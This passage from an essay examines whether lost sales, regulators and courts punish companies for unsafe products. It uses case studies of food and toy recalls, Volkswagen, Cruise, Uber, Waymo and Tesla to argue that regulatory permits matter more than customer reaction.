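A company that is deciding how much to spend on safety should care about all the profit that a scandal would cost it, including profit in later years. Money lost later matters less, so the company discounts it. If d₁ is the profit lost in the first period, d₂ the profit lost in the second, and r the interest rate per period, the cost of lost sales is

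d₁/(1 + r) + d₂/(1 + r)² + d₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Suppose a company earns $250 million a quarter and the interest rate is 8% a year. After a scandal, its profit is 80% below normal in the first quarter, 40% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth, and then recovers completely. The losses are $200 million, $100 million, $50 million and $25 million, which are worth about $363 million today. If the company could otherwise expect to earn $250 million a quarter forever, it would be worth about $12.9 billion without the scandal, so the scandal costs it less than 3% of its value.

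A rival that permanently loses 5% of its profit loses about $643 million, nearly twice as much, though newspapers would hardly report the fall.

If the first company faces a 5% chance of such a scandal each year, the sales it could lose justify spending up to about $18 million a year to remove the risk. If the accident behind the scandal would do $1 billion of harm, spending up to $50 million a year would be worthwhile for society.

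Chipotle's profits recovered slowly after its food-poisoning outbreaks, which increased the total cost. From 2016 to 2019, its profits fell short of the 2015 level by a total of about $1.2 billion, or about $1 billion after discounting at 8%. That is more than two years of its 2015 profit. Other factors also affected those profits, and the company might have kept growing without the outbreaks, so the true cost could be lower or higher.

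Growth could make even a short interruption expensive for an AI company. The calculation assumes a steady market, in which customers who leave for six months can come back to much the same choice. But while millions of people are choosing their first chatbot or taking their first robotaxi ride, a six-month interruption may lead some customers to get used to a rival instead. Rapid growth can also hide the loss, however, because new customers replace those who leave.

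### When recovery means repair

A quick recovery may also mean that the company fixed the problem. Kraft's peanut butter returned only after the company had improved testing at its own plant and its supplier's, and Tylenol came back in a package that was harder to tamper with. Discipline from customers ought to work this way, because a company whose customers never came back would have nothing to gain from making its product safer after a failure.

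This reply has some merit, but it concerns what happens after the accident. Before it happens, the company has to decide how careful to be. If it expects that fixing a fault will win customers back within a year, it may reasonably wait to see whether the fault causes trouble, although the repair won't help the people hurt in the meantime.

The reply also assumes that customers come back because the product is safer. The students in Dawar and Pillutla's experiments responded to apologies, recalls and refunds, which show that a company is willing to make amends for a mistake but reveal little about whether it will make another. After a chatbot scandal, the company can announce that it has retrained the model, but users can't inspect the result any better than Chipotle's customers could inspect the lettuce, so they might forgive a cosmetic fix as readily as a real one.

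Even a real fix can be too narrow. Despite Johnson & Johnson's three seals, another woman died in 1986 after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule. The company then stopped selling its non-prescription medicines in capsules.

### Do rivals gain or share the blame?

The calculation so far has left out competitors. A company's failure can help or hurt its rivals' sales or standing, an effect called a spillover.

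In the peanut butter recall, the main rival, Sanitarium, told shoppers that its own product was safe, spent 36 times as much on advertising as before, and roughly tripled its sales. After Eta and Kraft returned, Sanitarium's weekly sales averaged 47% more than before the crisis, at a higher price. Gains like these increase the punishment, because the careless company loses sales to a competitor that now has more money to spend. Cleeren and colleagues found in the 60 recalls they studied that brands lost more share in concentrated markets, perhaps because the remaining companies were strong enough to take advantage.

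Sanitarium still picked up only about 28% of the missing sales. At the supermarket chain in the study, Eta and Kraft together had been selling about 12,500 kilograms a week, and Sanitarium's weekly sales rose by about 3,500 kilograms. The rest of the demand went to smaller brands or other foods, or disappeared.

Blame can also spread to companies that did nothing wrong. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied a wave of American toy recalls in 2007, most of them for lead in toys that came from China. They used monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007:

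- When a manufacturer had recalled one type of toy, its Christmas sales of that type were about 30% lower.
- Manufacturers with no recalls at all sold about 25% less at Christmas than in 2005.
- Manufacturers with recalls did better in their unaffected types of toy than the manufacturers that had recalled nothing.

The second figure is uncertain because toys go in and out of fashion, which makes it hard to know exactly what Christmas sales would have been without the recalls. But video game sales rose by about 43% that year and book sales were roughly flat, so a general fall in spending doesn't explain the drop. The journal version, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), also reports large losses for companies that had recalled nothing.

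Unaffected types of toy may have sold better simply because parents didn't know who made them. Many parents don't know that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys, so a Mattel recall wouldn't lead them to avoid Fisher-Price. Freedman and colleagues conclude that lost sales may not cost a sufficiently large and diversified company much. A company that puts the same AI model into several products under different names could benefit in the same way.

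In earlier work on airlines, Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes had little or no effect on demand. Few product failures are more vivid than a plane crash, so the finding casts serious doubt on the idea that customers will reliably punish a company for one. Passengers may trust aviation regulators to have dealt with the cause, or they may have no other convenient flight.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows that one company's failure can also hurt its rivals. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that reduced pollution only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich, Fan and Ruzic, 2019) estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost about 105,000 US sales, worth $5.2 billion, because of the scandal. Some drivers switched to these brands from Volkswagen, but the damage to the reputation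 of German cars outweighed that gain.

Volkswagen sold more cars worldwide in 2016 than in 2015 and overtook Toyota as the largest carmaker. Its fines, compensation, repairs and legal costs eventually came to more than €30 billion. The scandal cost Volkswagen much more through regulators and courts than through lost sales.

When the public blames the whole industry for a failure, the careless company bears only part of the loss. Suppose a failure lowers its profits by $100 million and those of five rivals by $60 million each. The company bears only a quarter of the industry's $400 million loss. It also loses only $40 million relative to each rival, which matters when they are competing for customers and investment. The rivals have a reason to press for common safety standards, since their own care can't fully protect them.

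When a large company has a public failure, more of the damage may fall on its rivals than when a small one does. Borah and Tellis, whose work the 2017 review summarises, studied 34 car recalls by Toyota, Honda, Chrysler and Nissan. Negative online discussion of one brand spread to others and hurt their sales and share prices. The effect was stronger from a dominant brand to a smaller one, between brands from the same country, and when the company advertised an apology.

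### Do people blame all AI for one failure?

The same thing may happen to AI companies if people think AI systems are much alike. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in public services. Participants learned of a mistake by either an algorithm or a person, and then judged another algorithm or another person. They generalised the mistake more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems differ from each other less than people do.

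In the first experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), with 720 participants, a chatbot or a human assistant behaved immorally. Participants then thought worse of chatbots or human assistants in general, and the effect was about equally strong for both. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the wrongdoer had a name. Participants no longer thought worse of other humans because of what one named person had done, but they still thought worse of other AIs because of what one named AI had done.

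That result suggests that a distinctive brand name may not be enough to protect a careful AI company from being hurt by a careless rival's failure. If so, the careful company gains less from its care, and the careless one keeps some customers because they see no safer alternative.

But these experiments measured opinions shortly after people read about a failure, and nobody had to choose between competing products. Someone who uses one chatbot every day may know how it differs from the others. Toy buyers in 2007 had reason to suspect the whole industry, because most manufacturers used factories in China and the recalls concerned the paint. AI companies often use similar methods, so users who generalise from one system to another will sometimes be right. When two companies sell products built on the same model, users may even trust one product too much after the other fails.

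## Did a single crash end Cruise and Uber's self-driving programme?

Cruise and Uber's self-driving programmes both ended within three years of one of their cars hitting a pedestrian, and both crashes made news worldwide. People who think markets punish unsafe AI, including Narayanan and Kapoor, cite these two companies because they did not recover, whereas Kraft's peanut butter, Tylenol and Chipotle more or less did. But much else happened between the crashes and the end of the programmes, and customers had little to do with most of it.

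### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise was expanding fast in the summer of 2023. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour (*CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*, 2023). City officials had opposed the permits, complaining that robotaxis blocked traffic and got in the way of fire crews. A week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then had Cruise halve its fleet in the city.

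On the evening of 2 October, a woman walked into a crossing against a red light, and a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise car, which braked hard but still ran her over before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. According to Cruise, an engineering firm that analysed the crash also found an error in the car's map data. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't detect this.

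The software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet, according to notes on the investigation by Luu, a software engineer. The car stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software misclassified the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault. She survived with serious injuries.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The first news reports left out the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi, and Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct them. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage, its largest spike for any incident, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again after the collision. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed its regulators later that morning. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its owner General Motors (GM),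 later reconstructed these events from 88 interviews and more than 200,000 documents, in a report published by Cruise (2024).

The officials came away with very different pictures of the crash:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, saw a video that kept freezing and that a Cruise engineer paused at the moment of impact. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon but left the dragging out of its first two written reports.
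- DMV officials said that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. They learned of the dragging from another government agency, and Cruise gave them the full video ten days after the meeting.
- The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, heard about the crash by phone. Cruise's employee said he offered to show the video, and the analyst who took the call said he didn't. The commission waited until 19 October for the full video.
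- San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the whole video on the afternoon after the crash, noticed the car moving again and asked about it.

Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in any of these conversations. The plan was to play the video and answer any questions. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. It also fits poorly with the charge Cruise later accepted in a deal with federal prosecutors. The charge was that Cruise gave NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

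Cruise's managers were plainly afraid of bad publicity. That fear led them to work through the night on the part of the story that cleared the company and to leave out the rest, but it did not make them cautious about the cars. According to Luu, when safety and engineering staff asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive and the chief operating officer said no.

A general problem with relying on publicity is that a company can reduce the loss it expects from bad news either by doing less harm or by disclosing less of it. Once a crash has happened, the company can reduce the loss from that crash only by disclosing less.

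### From suspension to closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its reasons were that the cars might not respond safely when an incident involved a pedestrian, and that Cruise's failure to mention the dragging had made it harder to judge the cars' safety. Cruise lost the right to carry paying passengers in driverless cars at the same time, because that permission depended on the DMV's permits, as the commission noted in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023).

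Within days Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. In November it recalled 950 of them to install software that would have kept the car still on 2 October, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* describes plans for robotaxis in more than a dozen cities, which Cruise cancelled. According to The Robot Report, GM talked instead of relaunching in one city at a "more deliberate" pace. Cruise never relaunched the driverless service. On 10 December 2024, fourteen months after the crash, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and move Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance systems for private cars.

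### Would full disclosure have saved Cruise?

Cruise would probably have kept its permits, or got them back fairly soon, if it had told the DMV everything on the first morning. The DMV had halved the fleet in August after the collision with the fire engine, and it could have imposed a similar limit until Cruise fixed the software. Its officials were still open to Cruise's expansion in mid-October. After a tense meeting on 16 October, one of them indicated that he wanted to deal with the crash before discussing the expansion plan. A highway patrol official said his colleagues felt "punked", but that he was still Cruise's advocate. A week later, Cruise heard from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it believed it had never seen the full video.

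The case is not certain, though. The DMV's first reason concerned the cars themselves and would have applied however frank Cruise had been. If the DMV had learned of the dragging on 3 October, it might have suspended the permits three weeks sooner. NHTSA was also looking into three other events involving Cruise cars and pedestrians. Quinn Emanuel didn't assess whether the cars were safe, so its review can't settle the matter. Still, any suspension would probably have been shorter if Cruise had shared the complete video, because it would have had only the engineering to fix. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain both what went wrong with the car and why it hadn't shared the video.

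Cruise was also losing money, and keeping its permits would not have solved that. On the day of the suspension, GM (2023) reported that Cruise had lost $1.9 billion on revenue of $76 million in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash. It had lost $1.4 billion in the same period a year earlier. KQED puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion.

GM (2024) didn't mention the crash in its statement on closing the robotaxi business. It blamed the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

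Companies rarely give a scandal as the reason for closing a business, and the crash had worsened the problems GM did cite, which were growing competition and the time and cost of expanding. Competition grew partly because Waymo kept expanding while Cruise was off the road. Expansion looked slower and more expensive because Cruise had to start again in one city. Cruise still made an operating loss of $3.0 billion in 2024, a year with no driverless service, according to GM (2025). Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* cites both cost and reputation, calling the market "costly and full of reputational pitfalls" for GM.

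GM also had a reason to put up with the losses. Fortune (2023) explains that Cruise gave GM a chance to persuade investors to value it like a software company instead of a carmaker. That was hard to do while the cars were off the road.

How much a parent company can afford to lose also matters. Cruise's operating loss in 2023 was $3.5 billion, about a third of GM's net income that year. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, had a net income of about $74 billion, so the same loss would have been less than 5% of its net income. A parent that rich could have waited out a suspension of a year or two if it still believed in the technology.

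The crash and Cruise's failure to disclose it fully probably brought the company's closure forward, and may have caused it. If Cruise had disclosed everything, it might have lasted longer, but GM might still have lost patience and closed it. With Alphabet's money, Cruise would quite likely have survived even the disclosure failure, which suggests that the punishment depended heavily on who was funding the company.

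### Elaine Herzberg's death

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

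The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. The employee was watching a video on her phone.

The investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly and supervising its drivers poorly, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The investigators also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too lightly.

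Uber stopped all its road tests immediately. Three days later the police released footage from the car, and on 26 March Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing and called the footage disturbing. Ducey had welcomed Uber to the state after it quarrelled with California over permits. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May, and about 300 people lost their jobs. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

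### Why Uber sold

Uber's programme continued long after the crash. In December 2018, Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh, with Pennsylvania's permission. In April 2019, thirteen months after Herzberg's death, Toyota, the parts supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. These investors knew about the crash and had ample opportunity to ask about the unit's safety culture.

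Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, in December 2020. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received about a quarter of its shares, so the deal was hardly an ordinary sale. It valued the unit at around $4 billion, well below its valuation a year earlier.

The biggest change between the crash and the sale was the pandemic. In the spring of 2020 Uber's ride bookings fell by about three-quarters, and it cut around 6,700 jobs. It had promised investors a profit, and a research programme years from earning money was an obvious thing to drop. The crash had set the programme back, because it kept the cars off the road for nine months and led to the loss of the main test site. A stronger programme might have been harder to give up. But Lyft, Uber's main American rival, whose cars had not killed anyone, sold its own self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million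 only four months after Uber's sale. Cost therefore seems to explain more of Uber's decision than the safety failure does.

### How the fines compare with the permits

Cruise paid three penalties for what it failed to report:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |
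| Total | | $2,112,500 |

In the first nine months of 2023, Cruise was losing about $7 million a day, so the three penalties together equalled roughly seven hours of losses. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024), or a little over one day's losses.

Claims Journal (2024) reports that the state fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information. Cruise had offered $75,000, but a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission had asked why it should not pay the full amount. No company that loses millions of dollars a day will disclose a damaging fact to avoid a fine of $7,500 a day. The federal settlements did add some supervision. NHTSA required quarterly meetings and regular reports on Cruise's mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years.

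Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than the fines did. Investors had valued Cruise at about $30 billion in 2021, and after the suspension the company reportedly cut its own estimate of its share value by more than half. Even if Cruise's value had already fallen to $10 billion by October 2023, losing half of that would be $5 billion, over 2,000 times the total fines. Not all of the drop came from the suspension, since investors also learned something about Cruise's technology and managers, but very little of it can have been lost fares. GM had hoped Cruise would bring in $1 billion a year in revenue by 2025, which it could not do without permits.

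Most of this penalty came from a regulator's order rather than from lost trust. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, but Cruise kept carrying passengers for another 18 days, until the DMV's order ended the service within a morning.

Publicity still contributed, probably by making it harder for officials to do nothing. The DMV asked Cruise for a more complete video four days after the Forbes story, and Arizona's governor acted five days after the police released their video. But this pressure led to large losses only because the companies needed officials' permission to use the roads. That requirement had less effect on Uber, which had already stopped testing and which another state later allowed to resume.

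The size of each company's loss also had little to do with how badly the victim was hurt. Investors valued Uber's self-driving unit in the billions a year after Herzberg died. Cruise lost its service, its leaders and eventually its owner's support, although the woman in San Francisco survived. Cruise's potential loss depended on how much business it expected to do with its permits.

### Why two failures prove little

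People remember Cruise and Uber because both had a notorious crash and both programmes ended. To know whether the crashes mattered, we would also need to look at companies that carried on after a bad crash and companies that closed without one. Lyft's self-driving unit belongs to the second group. So does Argo AI, a self-driving company that Ford and Volkswagen funded with billions of dollars and closed in October 2022 without a comparable scandal. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

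Self-driving programmes were closing for lack of money throughout this period. If half of them would have ended within three years anyway, there was a one in four chance that both companies would have closed their programmes without the crashes. The record of events at Cruise is better evidence than the count of failures because it shows how the crash and the missing information led to the suspension, but it covers only one company in one state.

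The two cases also provide little evidence about deterrence. Cruise had seen what happened to Uber, and the DMV had halved Cruise's fleet only weeks before the crash. Cruise still put cars on the road that could drag a person, and then kept quiet about the dragging. Other companies may have learned more from Uber's experience, but any crashes they avoided as a result would not appear in the record.

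## What has happened to Waymo and Tesla after repeated incidents?

Cruise lost its driverless service three weeks after one crash. In little more than a year, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses about 30 times, hit a child, drove into a flood and entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, yet Waymo carried more passengers than ever over the same period. Tesla's driver-assistance systems have been involved in many fatal crashes, and Tesla is still one of the most valuable companies in the world. Both companies are doing far better than you would expect if a single shocking failure could ruin a company.

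### School buses, floods and roadworks

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025 Waymo changed how its cars' software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a bus but drove on because the software determined that they were in the bus's way, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated every car by 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

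In November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, schools in Austin, Texas, reported five more cases of its vehicles illegally passing school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The schools had counted 24 violations in all by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). School districts in Austin and Atlanta, which cannot order robotaxis off the road, asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, and Austin was still asking in January.

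On 23 January a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo said that she had run out from behind a parked car and that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Two federal agencies opened investigations. Within two weeks Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. The investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the collision, but they evidently still went ahead with the investment afterwards.

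In April an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road in San Antonio, slowed and drove into it. That same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather, and it then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. The following April, its cars drove past closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the roadworks or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. One passenger told their fiancée, "We're dead." Waymo offered three free rides worth up to $40 each, according to The Next Web's *Waymo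 issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

Waymo stopped all freeway driving on 19 May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and had new software on all of them by the end of the month. According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June. Passengers seem to have waited longer, since press reports date the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

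Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. The company recorded eight cases between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three of the cars drove into roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely on social media (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

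On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a police officer is directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each recall seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane problem was still to stay off freeways.

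The recalls cost Waymo very little. It owns all the cars and can repair them with a software update, so it doesn't have to buy parts, pay dealers or contact owners. It had finished updating the cars for the school-bus fault two weeks before it decided on a recall. Losing access to freeways costs it more, because passengers pay for those trips.

### Did passengers lose trust?

California makes robotaxi companies report how many rides they give. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the figures up to September:

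| Period in 2026 | Waymo rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| April, the peak before the freeway pause | 330,400 |
| June | about 315,000 |
| July and August | about 288,000 |
| September | about 357,000 |

September's total of 1,528,823 rides was a record, 50% higher than a year earlier. The loss of freeway service could explain the dip before it at least as well as fear after the roadworks incidents. Without freeways, a trip across Los Angeles or out to an airport takes much longer, so a passenger who trusts Waymo might still call an Uber. Rides fell after freeway service stopped and passed their old peak once it returned. The average trip also grew from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third, though Hubbard thinks a larger service area and airport trips may explain part of that increase.

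Public fear that faded over the summer would have produced much the same curve. A better test would use cities where Waymo had never offered freeway rides. It offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). People in the other eight could read the same news but lost no service, so a fall in rides there would point to lost trust. California's figures don't cover those cities, so they can't be used for this test.

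Even if lost trust caused the whole fall from April's peak, Waymo would have lost only about 42,000 rides a week for nine weeks, or around 375,000 rides. At $20 a ride, that is $7.5 million, less than Alphabet earned in an average hour of 2023.

This leaves out growth Waymo might otherwise have had, and September's rides were only 8% above April's peak. But demand does not look weak. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began opening its service to the public there in September. Regulators were also allowing Waymo to expand. California approved a large expansion in August, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported more growth two weeks before the November order.

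### How safe are the cars?

Passengers may have stayed because the cars are safe. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. These are Waymo's own numbers, but Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who argues publicly for driverless cars, writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. Waymo also reported fewer collisions in California, down from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, although its cars drove 18% further.

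The most important objection to such comparisons is that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so a record built up over years may describe a product that no longer exists. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this point to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*. The school-bus fault, for example, appeared with one software release. Illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, and even if it did, the fault would barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

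The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo chooses where its cars drive and keeps them away from some of the worst conditions, so a fair benchmark has to use similar roads and weather. Deaths are still too few for a precise comparison. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in 270 million miles. Slotkin counts two deaths in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars and finds the Waymo at fault in neither.

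The 82% figure is still useful, and Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people than human drivers on the same city streets. But it mostly covers city streets, because passengers could take freeway trips for only about half a year before June, and it can't show whether the cars are safe around roadworks.

### Did California punish the right thing?

The incidents behind the November order involved no injuries or collisions. That makes the order look harsh, particularly given Waymo's good overall record and how these incidents compare with those involving school buses and the child in Santa Monica.

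Waymo's 24 harmless incidents are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each car that enters a closed lane had a 5% chance of hitting somebody, there would still be a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) that 24 of them hit nobody. At that risk, and at a pace of eleven incidents in 40 days, a car would hit somebody about every ten weeks, at freeway speed, and the workers in those lanes have no protection and never chose to ride in a robotaxi. The real risk may be far lower, but we can't tell from this record. It also contains less information than the count suggests, because the seven cars on 18 May probably made the same mistake in much the same place.

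The order also followed a failed repair. Waymo had already stopped once, changed its software and added measures to keep its cars away from planned roadworks. After that, a regulator that waited for an injury before acting would have been relying on luck to prevent one.

The freeway ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways, because some passengers will drive themselves or ride with a human driver instead. The DMV limited this risk by leaving the cars on city streets. It also tied the length of the ban to the repair, so Waymo loses money every week until it fixes the problem. Waymo knows what will end the ban, but it is less clear what would bring back customers who leave in anger.

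The DMV seems to have penalised the right fault. The video of the car dodging the police got the attention and may have hurried the DMV along, but the DMV's stated reason was the repeated entry into roadworks, which was less dramatic but more dangerous. It suspended the permit over near misses, which hardly ever reduce a company's sales.

It happened because Waymo needs the DMV's permission to drive in California. Passing a school bus probably endangers children as much as entering a closed lane endangers workers, but no regulator took away any part of Waymo's service for it. NHTSA can press for recalls but does not license robotaxis, so in November 2025 one of its officials could only ask Waymo by email whether it had stopped driving at school times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA took until November 2026 to open an investigation into whether the December recall had worked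 (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). By then, according to Waymo, it had gone eight months without a school-bus citation.

### Tesla's shared responsibility

A driver who uses Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, remains legally responsible for the car. In 2024 NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers misusing Autopilot in ways Tesla could have foreseen. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to give drivers more warnings. NHTSA soon began to investigate whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it had been in 20 more crashes.

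For years Tesla defended itself successfully by blaming the driver. That changed with a case over an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the blame to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defendant's side, describes this as the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied to Autopilot.

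The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the award, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce Tesla's total from $243 million to about $172 million. Business groups also filed briefs supporting Tesla. The appeal was still pending in August, more than seven years after the crash, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), so Tesla may still end up paying nothing.

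In 2022 California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers by marketing its driver assistance as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. A judge agreed in December 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV first gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and Tesla avoided the suspension, according to a headline linked from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The threat changed what Tesla calls its product in California, but the process took more than three years and was about wording. Tesla doesn't need a driverless permit to sell driver assistance, because a person is legally driving, so the DMV had nothing it could withdraw as quickly as it withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways.

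### Whom do people blame?

The jury in Florida divided the blame much as people do in experiments. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that the public, including juries, may therefore underreact to faults in such cars.

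When there is no driver, the bias can reverse. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) described to participants accidents in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants still held its maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position, apparently because they could more easily imagine the automated car avoiding the accident. Cruise may have suffered from this, since a human driver was the first to hit the woman in San Francisco. Slotkin adds that people find it harder to forgive a machine than a person because there is often nobody to forgive.

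Although these experiments used invented crashes and real juries hear weeks of evidence, both results suggest that a company can reduce its share of the blame by keeping a person nominally in charge. If a company pays for a third of the harm from its crashes and loses nothing else, it gains from a precaution only if each $1 spent prevents more than $3 of harm. The driver pays for the rest, which gives them a reason to watch the road, but they can't redesign the software to detect when nobody is watching.

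### What did the crashes cost Tesla?

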